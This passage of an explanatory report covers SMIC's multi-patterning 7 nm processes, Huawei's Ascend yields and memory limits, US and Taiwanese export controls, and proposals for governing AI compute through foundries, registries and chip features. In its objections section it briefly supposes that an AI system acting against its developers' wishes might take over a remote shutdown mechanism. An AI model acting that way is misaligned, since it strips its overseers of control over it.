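| Transistor fins | 32 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Next two wiring layers | 38 and 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Fifth to seventh wiring layers | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |

To make the fins, SMIC probably starts by printing temporary lines 128 nm apart. It coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and then removes the lines. Two strips of film remain for each original line, 64 nm apart. SMIC then repeats the cycle, using these strips as the temporary lines, to get strips 32 nm apart.

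This produces only long parallel lines. SMIC needs more masks to cut the lines to length and block them where it doesn't want a wire, and each mask must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometers. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, analyzes an SMIC patent application in which one mask both prints the looser features and blocks some of the fine ones, which saves a step.

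TSMC's N6 process is almost as dense as SMIC's, but its lowest wires are about 40 nm apart, so double patterning is enough to print them. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC reaches the same density with more steps, higher costs and less control over the result.

### The Kirin 9000S and later processes

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without saying who had made its new processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights took the phone apart and found features on the processor's die that suggested SMIC had made it. The gates, fins and lowest wires were finer than those in SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those in a 5 nm chip, so TechInsights identified the process as N+2, SMIC's second version of 7 nm.

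TSMC had stopped shipping to Huawei three years earlier. The new die was 107 square millimeters, only 2% larger than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made at 5 nm, but at 7 nm the same area holds fewer transistors. Huawei also cut the AI cores from three to two. Ahmad and Wagner think it did this to save space.

SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 on N+3, the next version of its process. Ahmad and Wagner measured its density at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found the process significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Nvidia's newest processors use a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimeter, according to Epoch AI.

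Density is also a poor guide to power use. An Apple phone core designed to save power does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5 watts. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs and part from SMIC's process.

SMIC can still make its transistors smaller without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could reach 138 million transistors per square millimeter, about the density of the 5 nm process TSMC introduced in 2020. A later N+5 could reach 164 million if SMIC moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Every further step needs more masks or new equipment, and TSMC is advancing too. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

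### Yield and price

Large AI dies suffer most from a process with many defects, because one bad spot can ruin the whole die. In a simple model, the share of good dies falls exponentially with area:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. The table applies the same defect density to two Ascend AI processors, each of which needs two working dies.

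| Chip | Die area | Dies per wafer | Share good | Finished chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 25 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 7 |

These figures depend on the 70% assumption, and Huawei can use some defective dies by switching off their faulty cores. But 18% is close to the 20% yield reported for Cambricon's processors. Tom's Hardware put TSMC's yield above 60% in test runs of its much newer 2 nm process. The calculation may also explain why Huawei gave the Ascend 950 smaller dies than the 910C, which used many dies made by TSMC.

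Prices are harder to establish. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relays a claim by unnamed industry sources that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with a third of the yield. Together these would make a working die 4.5 times as expensive:

1.5 ÷ (1/3) = 4.5

This is third-hand information about a process that SMIC had not finished.

High costs may not stop SMIC from making more advanced chips. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* argued that repeated patterning could take the company to 5 nm and perhaps 3 nm, and that China could ignore the losses for the sake of national security. SMIC as a whole is profitable. In the spring of 2026 it had its first $3 billion quarter, used 93.7% of its capacity, and told customers to expect "fairer pricing", according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.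 Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion. But the AI-related products that SMIC credited for the increase were power, memory and controller chips, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Older processes can make many of these, so SMIC's profits don't show that its 7 nm lines cover their costs.

### How many wafers China can make

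Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast, based on its own research, that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of the year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's unnamed sources, who put the whole country's advanced output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. They said China wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some described a plan to add another 500,000 by 2030.

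Part of the difference may come from comparing installed capacity with actual output. A factory that is still fixing a new process can have enough machines for 45,000 wafers but finish far fewer.

The difference determines whether Huawei has enough dies. TMTPost's July 2026 column *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity at 43% and Cambricon's at 11%. The table multiplies both capacity figures by Huawei's share, subtracts the wafers needed for an assumed 30 million phone chips a year, and uses the yields calculated above.

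| | 20,000 wafers a month | 45,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's wafers per year | 103,000 | 232,000 |
| Left after phone chips | 10,000 | 139,000 |
| Possible Ascend 950s | 0.24 million | 3.5 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. That estimate fits the higher capacity figure better, unless SMIC's yields are well above those in the table or Huawei gets dies from other factories.

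Smaller designers have less certain access to SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. Huawei could have enough dies while the companies behind it in the queue do not.

Other Chinese foundries may add to the supply. Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry, has reportedly begun making 7 nm-class chips and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner wrote that SMIC was licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on the government's orders. With a second supplier, US restrictions on SMIC alone would do less to limit Chinese production.

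Huawei is also building its own factories. SemiAnalysis estimated that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. SemiAnalysis cited reporting that Huawei's factories could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. There is little sign that this has happened. In February 2026 Nikkei's sources were still describing Huawei-linked chipmakers as part of a planned expansion, and Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to rely mainly on SMIC.

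### Why foundry controls depend on equipment controls

SMIC has much less to lose than TSMC by supplying a listed designer. To limit what SMIC can make for such customers, the US has to limit the machines SMIC can buy.

SMIC replaces one EUV exposure with repeated patterning, which takes several rounds of coating and etching, so it needs more deposition and etching equipment for each finished wafer. A shortage of this equipment reduces its monthly output even if it has enough lithography machines.

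The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted American chipmaking tools in October 2022 and added more types a year later. But a foreign toolmaker could still sell SMIC a machine that was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product approach to chipmaking tools. One new rule applies to certain destinations, including China, and another to companies that BIS marks with a footnote 5 on the Entity List.

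A foreign-made tool of a listed type can now need a US license because its maker used specified American technology or software, or because of the chips inside it. For example, a company in Singapore might build an etching machine from its own designs and control it with a chip made at TSMC. TSMC could not have produced that chip without American equipment, so the machine can come under US rules even if it has no American parts. BIS used the same reasoning for Huawei's phone chips in 2020.

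The largest gap is in Japan and the Netherlands, which the US routinely exempts because they have their own export controls. SemiAnalysis wrote that the two countries often adopt matching rules six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies use the delay to buy years' worth of equipment. It added that ASML could still sell China the NXT:1980, a DUV machine capable of 7 nm-class production, even for some SMIC plants.

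China is also trying to get more from the chipmaking machines it already has. Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, so that older transistors take up less space on the chip's surface. Epoch AI found that export controls do not cover most of the tools for joining the layers. But Huawei intends to try the technique on phone chips first and will not use it in an Ascend processor until 2030. Stacking two large dies also worsens the yield problem, because both must work.

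### Memory as the tighter limit

Each Ascend 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, so the number Huawei can finish is:

processors = the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

BIS restricted exports of HBM in the same December 2024 rule, which it announced on December 2, but gave suppliers until December 31 to comply. Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month, according to SemiAnalysis, which put China's total supply of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

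China's own supply of HBM is much smaller. SemiAnalysis expected the memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of these processors. It calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million that year if it had unlimited HBM. It also noted that Chinese negotiators had asked the US to relax its HBM controls but not for access to TSMC or lithography machines, which suggests that they too saw memory as the main obstacle.

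Huawei responded by putting slower memory in some of its processors. The Ascend 950PR probably uses memory similar to that in phones, with half the 910C's bandwidth. Huawei designed the chip to process users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed than generating the answers does. Huawei keeps its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for another version, the 950DT.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up these sources of memory. The last column is calculated from Epoch's figures, counting each 950 as about half an Nvidia H100.

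| Memory | Processor | Units in 2026 | Approximate share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, probably Chinese, memory | 950PR | 750,000 | 43% |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 39% |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 14% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 5% |

The first figure comes from a press report on Huawei's plans. For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's forecasts of CXMT's wafer production. It inferred the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, and it calls that estimate highly speculative.

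SemiAnalysis had forecast about 300,000 processors for 2026, compared with Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Their estimates of how many processors Chinese HBM can support are close, but SemiAnalysis assumed that foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025, that no more would be smuggled in, and that slower memory was unsuitable for leading AI models. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units supports Epoch AI's forecast.

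Epoch AI estimates that that total equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce in 2026. More than two-fifths of the total depends on foreign HBM that China can no longer legally buy. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million.

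The forecasts could prove too low, because Huawei has been moving faster than it planned. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and CXMT began mass production of a new generation of memory. However, the new CXMT chips were for phones and similar devices, and an earlier launch date does not show how many processors Huawei can make.

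### Whether the cutoff sped up Chinese production

Many critics of the controls argue that the US created the competitor it feared. The Chinese industry observers quoted by Ma call the switch to domestic chips irreversible, whatever the US does next. SMIC now earns 90.8% of its revenue in China, and James describes the country's AI demand as a captive market that SMIC gained through sanctions. In *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, Yu (2026) attributes the rapid construction of new capacity to China's need to control production that foreign suppliers might interrupt.

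Huawei's behavior is the best evidence for this view. In 2020 the head of its consumer business said it had not invested in manufacturing. Four years later it was one of the world's largest buyers of chipmaking tools. It also had to work without American design software, so Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities built their own. Companies that kept access to TSMC invested much less in chipmaking and design software. Xiaomi, for example, kept ordering its phone processors from TSMC even though SMIC was already making Huawei's.

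BIS wrote in its 2024 rule that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry "for decades". BIS was defending its own policy, but the history supports the claim. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, before the US put Huawei on the Entity List. CXMT is a useful comparison because BIS had still not put it on the Entity List by September 2025, when it could already process more than 250,000 memory wafers a month. The comparison is imperfect, since SemiAnalysis reported that CXMT had expected to be put on the Entity List and had stockpiled tools in advance.

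These positions conflict less than they seem to. China wanted its own advanced foundries before 2020, and the cutoff probably made it build them faster by giving SMIC customers who had nowhere else to go. But the equipment and memory controls have slowed production, which is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Without those controls, cutting designers off from TSMC would have been much more likely to backfire.

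It is unknown how much the cutoff sped up China's progress. Estimating this would require data on SMIC's investment plans from before May 2020, its wafer output and yield for each process, and the subsidies for its 7 nm lines. It would also require knowing which Ascend dies SMIC made, because the diverted TSMC dies make Chinese production in 2024 and 2025 look larger than it was.

The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence, because it pushes designers such as Xiaomi toward SMIC all at once. If the cutoff speeds up Chinese production, new investment should follow. But at first, phone chips would compete with AI processors for SMIC's wafers. SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2025 that SMIC could make more AI chips because TSMC was still serving China's other phone makers.

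The quality of Chinese AI models is a poor measure of China's progress in chipmaking, because many of these models depend on Nvidia chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, still ran its models mostly on Western hardware. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend processors but returned to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Other Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, and those chips do not appear in China's import figures. To tell how much a model depends on chips made by SMIC, researchers would need to know which chips its developer used to train the model and run it for customers, where those chips were, and how long they were used.

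## Foundries as a control point for AI computing power

Export controls use foundries to keep powerful chips from particular companies and countries. Some researchers want governments to use them more broadly, to find out how much AI computing power exists and who has it, and to limit its use if necessary. They call this compute governance, after the industry's word for computing power. A government could apply it to its own AI companies, and it does not depend on rivalry with China.

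### Why chips are easier to control than software

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost once someone has published or stolen it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identified four properties that make them easier to control:

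- Detectability: training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data center. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts.
- Excludability: whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
- Quantifiability: a regulator can count chips and measure their speed.
- Concentrated supply: in 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market at 10 nm and below, and Samsung had the rest.

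A regulator could use these properties to see who is able to build powerful AI, direct computing power toward some projects rather than others, and cut off developers who break safety rules. It could do this while leaving most of the chip industry alone. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022, data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of chips at 7 nm and below, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

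AI chips have been compared to uranium, which is also hard to produce and has both safe and dangerous uses. The comparison has limits, because inspectors can infer much more about the purpose of enriched uranium than about that of a trained AI model.

### What the fabless model adds

A regulator tracking AI computing power would have far fewer advanced chip factories to monitor than data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses registering every data center that uses more than 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. That would mean thousands or tens of thousands of sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips below 14 nm in 2023.

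Nvidia, Google, Amazon and the start-ups that design AI processors have no chip factories, so they all have to send their layouts to one of a few foundries. A regulator could also start with Nvidia, which sells most AI processors, but that would miss the ones designed by Google, Amazon and any start-up with enough money. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. It had the layout of each product and knew how many wafers it had made. If every designer had its own factory, a regulator would have to get this information from hundreds of companies, each with a reason to understate its output.

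TSMC's ten largest customers, all well-known companies, accounted for 76% of its revenue in 2024, according to the annual report excerpted by TechSoda. A regulator would learn more about unknown AI developers from the hundreds of smaller customers that make up the rest. Sophgo, whose dies ended up in Huawei's processors, was one of these smaller customers.

### From wafers to computing power

A regulator with a foundry's records could estimate how much computing power an order will produce. The first step is to work out how many dies fit on a wafer. A common approximation divides the wafer's area by the die's area and subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge:

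dies per wafer ≈ π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of the die. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 800 square millimeters, close to the size of the H100's, this gives:

88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies

If 60% of them work, the wafer yields about 38 good dies:

64 × 0.6 ≈ 38

The last step is to multiply by the performance of each die. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 990 × 16 = 15,840. One wafer therefore produces:

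38 × 15,840 ≈ 602,000 TPP

The regulator can also estimate how many wafers it takes to make the chips for training an AI model. Sastry and colleagues assumed that chips achieve 30% of their peak speed during training. At that rate, the 38 chips from one wafer perform about 8.8 × 10²² operations in 90 days. Dividing the total operations in a training run by that figure gives the number of wafers needed to finish it in 90 days, which the table shows for three amounts of training.

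| Amount of training | Operations | Wafers needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding model | Less than 10²³ | About 1 |
| GPT-4, estimated | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 230 |
| Reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked | 10²⁶ | About 1,140 |

The 230 wafers for GPT-4 would be little more than 1% of one month's output even by the lowest estimate of China's advanced production, which is fewer than 20,000 wafers a month. A regulator would need very accurate records to be sure that nobody had secretly made enough chips for such a model. It would be much more likely to notice a cluster many times larger, which a developer would need to compete with today's leading models.

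A single wafer's worth of chips could train AlphaFold 2 in three months, and biological models of that size could be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that restricting computing power is a poor way to control such specialized models. They also expected controls to weaken as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given ability and as developers learned to spread training across several smaller data centers. But as long as more computing power produces better models, the most capable ones will still need many chips.

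Some inputs to the estimate are more certain than others. The foundry knows the exact number of wafers and can measure the die in the layout. Yield is less certain, and the wafer would produce about 26 good dies at a 40% yield but about 51 at 80%. The foundry may also have to rely on the customer for the chip's speed, as TSMC did with Sophgo. The dies must then be made into finished processors. Huawei had enough dies in 2025 but too little high-bandwidth memory to finish them all, so its wafer count would have overstated its computing power.

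### Production reports and registries

Foundries already have to check some customers and report their chip orders to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every three months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a much wider system, in which all factories that make high-performance AI chips would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. Auditors would check the records, sometimes without warning. Governments could then refuse export licenses to companies whose reports looked suspicious.

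A foundry might underreport its output. Sastry and colleagues considered this unlikely but mentioned that it could be caught by putting measuring instruments on the production equipment or looking for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials. They also thought it would be very difficult to build a secret factory that makes unregistered "ghost chips" near the state of the art. SMIC is a more immediate problem, because it makes AI chips openly but has no reason to report them to a US regulator.

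A chip registry would track each processor after it left the factory. The manufacturer would give it a unique identifier, and every later seller and owner would have to report transfers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such a registry as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year to set up. That seems optimistic for existing chips, since many owners would have to come forward and smugglers would not. It is also unclear how best to mark the chips. One idea is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that identifies a chip by tiny manufacturing differences.

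The registry would be most useful if regulators compared reports from different companies. The number of dies a foundry ships should equal the number that packaging companies have used, scrapped or kept in stock. Sophgo would have had to explain what happened to nearly three million dies. It could have invented sales, but the supposed buyers would also have had to file false reports.

Foundries could also enforce a limit on total production. Sastry and colleagues discussed an annual quota on AI chips, which would slow the growth of computing power for everyone. They noted that a quota would raise prices, discourage investment in new factories and give the government no say in who got the chips. Alternatively, governments could buy most leading chips at market prices, then resell them or rent them out at a pace they chose. This "compute reserve" would preserve the incentive to build factories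 but give a great deal of power to the officials who ran it.

### Features built into the chip

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to provide a way to check whether advanced AI chips have been illegally diverted. The methods could include inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips. In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

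The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms for chips (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The bill counts "periodic on-site audits" as one such mechanism, but Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise prepare for them. The bill also allows software and firmware mechanisms, so companies could comply without involving a foundry.

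A location check can use the time a chip takes to answer a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back:

10 ms × 300 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The chip must therefore be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip appear farther away. The main weakness is the secret key that identifies the chip. If someone copies the key onto a computer in Singapore, that computer can answer instead. Hardware that protects the key makes copying it harder, and engineers have to design that hardware into the chip before manufacture.

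The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America reported that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. The account weakens the association's objection because Nvidia's engineers would be in a good position to know, though it comes from a supporter of the bill.

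Some researchers want chips to limit what their owners can do. Sastry and colleagues described chips that communicate at full speed only within an authorized group, which would make it hard to combine them into a large cluster. They also described chips that would slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renewed their digital license.

A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), adds a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip and can count the operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, which designers could adapt. Inspectors might also be able to add a FlexHEG device to existing chips, so this step would not have to happen at a foundry either.

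The table separates what a foundry could enforce from what other people would have to do later.

| Measure | At the foundry | Later in the chip's life |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Refuse customers it cannot identify | Investigators check who received the chips |
| Production reports | Report wafers, die area and transistors | Regulators compare them with packaging and sales |
| Chip registry | Mark each die | Packaging companies, sellers and owners report transfers |
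| Production quota | Stop at a set number of wafers | Regulators or the market decide who gets the chips |
| Location checks | Build in hardware that protects the key | Owners keep the chip connected, and officials follow up when it stops answering |
| Limits on use | Refuse layouts without an approved security circuit | Regulators renew licenses, and inspectors look for tampering |

Foundries have the most power before delivery, when they can withhold the chips. A foundry can check that a security circuit is in the layout, but the designer usually writes the firmware that controls it. Foundries also cannot control chips already in use. If governments introduced a registry or quota today, data centers would still contain millions of AI processors made before then.

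### Taiwan's own controls

The US government can restrict TSMC because its factories use American machines, but TSMC, as a Taiwanese company, must also obey Taiwanese law. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei, SMIC and about 600 other companies and organizations to its export-control list. Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to export controlled goods to anyone on the list. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei almost five years earlier because of US rules, so the listing mattered less for TSMC than for smaller suppliers of materials, equipment and factory services.

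Taiwan's penalties for unauthorized AI chip exports to China were still weak in June 2026, when such exports were not a crime, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Officials were considering stricter controls, which risked angering Beijing. Taiwan's leaders had also been uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had made the country's stock market the fifth largest in the world, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026).

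In October 2026 Taiwan announced that it would add AI servers and the latest chips to its controlled exports. Smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, linked the change to commitments in a US trade agreement that had cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. The fine is small compared with the price of a shipment of AI servers, so prison is probably the stronger deterrent.

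Taiwan can already prosecute some chip smuggling. That same month, prosecutors in New Taipei charged 10 people over an alleged scheme to send two American companies' military-grade chips to China through Hong Kong, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026). But that case and the October plan mainly concern finished goods passing through Taiwan, not what TSMC may manufacture.

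Taiwan's economic ministry planned to align local rules with the US foreign direct product rule, Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*. If Taiwan copied the rule's treatment of foundries, TSMC would have to follow it under Taiwanese law too, even if it somehow replaced all its American machines. Taiwan would also have to decide how closely to follow later US changes. A Taiwan-based researcher has advised against adopting every US listing automatically, and suggested that Taiwan review the companies the US listed before 2022 to close gaps in its own controls (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*, 2026).

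### American designers need TSMC too

AMD relies on TSMC for all its processor and graphics wafers at 7 nm or smaller, according to a company filing quoted by PolicyRisk. TSMC also makes Nvidia's AI processors and Apple's phone and computer chips. If TSMC stopped taking their orders, these companies would have the same problem HiSilicon had in 2020. They could at least turn to Samsung or Intel, but neither has enough spare capacity to replace TSMC.

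TSMC also depends on chip designers. Nvidia became its largest customer in 2025, apparently overtaking Apple, according to a Taiwan News article reposted on the SemiWiki forum. Nvidia brought in NT$726.9 billion (US$23.2 billion), or 19% of TSMC's revenue, up from 12% a year earlier. TSMC's filing does not name the customer, but Nvidia's chief executive had said that his company was now the largest.

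So far TSMC has used its position mainly to raise prices. *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, 2026) described increases of 5% to 10% on processes that account for 74% of the company's wafer business. Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm would have to pay more. The Taiwanese government has even less reason than TSMC to cut these companies off, since Taiwan depends on American weapons and political support against China. A Chinese blockade or attack is a greater danger to American designers, because it could stop production regardless of what TSMC or Taiwan wanted. TSMC's factories in Arizona reduce that risk but cannot yet replace those in Taiwan.

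### A US rule about foundry capacity

In January 2026 the US government tied some chip exports directly to foundry capacity. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that they would refuse. The policy covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants had to meet several conditions, including these:

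- The exports would not delay orders from customers in the United States.
- Making the chips would not take foundry capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced node for users in the United States.
- The total computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau would be no more than 50% of what the company had shipped to US customers in the same product.
- An independent American laboratory would test samples from every shipment in the United States.

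The easier policy applied only to exports from the United States. A processor that TSMC made in Taiwan would therefore have to be shipped to the United States for testing before it could go to China.

Suppose Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers. It could then apply to send up to 500,000 to China. The H200 has the same computing die as the H100, so at 38 good dies per wafer, this would take about 13,000 wafers:

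500,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 13,200

Those chips would have more than half the computing power of all the AI processors Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. BIS was prepared to let a large amount of TSMC's output go to Chinese buyers as long as an American company had designed the chips. The controls on foundries limit what Chinese designers can make, but China's computing power also depends on the licenses the US gives Nvidia.

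The condition on foundry capacity is hard to check. TSMC decides how to divide its production lines, and Nvidia does not know what every other customer would have ordered. Read strictly, the condition would rule out almost any 5/4 nm production for China while TSMC's lines at that node are full, because another customer could usually have used the wafers. Nvidia could reply that it had reserved the capacity for itself and would not have given it up. BIS said it would routinely confirm the accuracy of such certifications but did not say how it would judge that argument.

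### When control over a hub lasts

In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". Global networks often grow around a few hubs because sharing them is efficient. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman called these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect, respectively.

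One of their main examples was SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US government used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union. Like TSMC, SWIFT is not American, but it depended on access to the American economy.

Such power lasts as long as the government keeps its authority over the hub and the hub's users have no good alternative. The government's authority over advanced foundries looks fairly secure, since TSMC still relies on American machines and has grown more dependent on Nvidia. The lack of alternatives is less secure, since Chinese designers already have SMIC, which is a poor substitute for TSMC but is improving.

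Cutting off a foundry's customers can also make them harder to monitor. While a Chinese designer uses TSMC, the US can ask TSMC how many wafers the designer orders and how large its dies are. Once the designer moves to SMIC, US officials have to estimate these figures. TSMC knows exactly how many wafers it made for Sophgo, whereas outside estimates of China's advanced production differ by more than a factor of two. A government that wants to track Chinese computing power over the long term therefore has a reason to let some harmless orders go to TSMC. Unless BIS grants many licenses, the November 2026 rule restricts Chinese designers more tightly but deprives the US of much of this information.

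### Objections

So far the US has used its control over foundries mostly to stay ahead of China, the other leading AI power. That makes a registry of AI chips hard to present as a neutral safety measure, and China would have little reason to open SMIC's records to it. Supporters of international controls can answer that national rules are a start, because they create the reporting methods a later agreement would need. But China would probably ask for something in return, such as access to TSMC or to foreign memory, and the US would have to give up part of its lead to get a complete count of the world's AI chips.

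Unilateral controls can also weaken allies' support for the US. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying chips to China would encourage it to build a supply chain without American involvement. Foreign companies that lose Chinese customers also have reasons to avoid American technology. Taiwan's recent decisions suggest that this danger is manageable, at least while the US offers lower tariffs in return, but Taiwan could ask for more the next time Washington tightens its rules.

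Foundry controls could also harm ordinary chips. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving consumer hardware and non-AI chips out of compute governance and reviewing the thresholds at least once a year. The November 2026 rule does the opposite for Chinese designers, but that is a fault of this rule rather than of foundry controls in general. A foundry can easily distinguish a small television chip from an 800-square-millimeter AI die with high-bandwidth memory. Chips between these extremes are harder to regulate because a customer could combine many modest ones, so a regulator has to accept either some evasion or some harm to legitimate products.

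The most serious objection to compute governance as a whole is that it would give a few officials power over a technology that much of the economy may come to depend on. A government could use a chip registry to watch political opponents' computing projects, or withhold licenses from companies it disliked. Hackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might take over a remote shutdown mechanism. Because of these dangers, Sastry and colleagues suggested remote shutdown only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. They also called for legal limits on what regulators may demand, court review, and protection for whistleblowers.

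Another option is to divide the authority to start very large training runs among several parties, such as a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, with each holding part of the required digital key. This would prevent any one party from approving a dangerous project alone, but it would also let any one of them block a useful project.

Production reports need much less power of this kind. The layouts, which contain the most valuable secrets of Nvidia, AMD and their competitors, can stay at the foundry. For the wafer calculation, a regulator needs only the customer's name, the number of wafers, the die size and estimates of yield and performance. Even this information would reveal a company's production plans months before its products went on sale, so foreign spies and competitors would try to get it.
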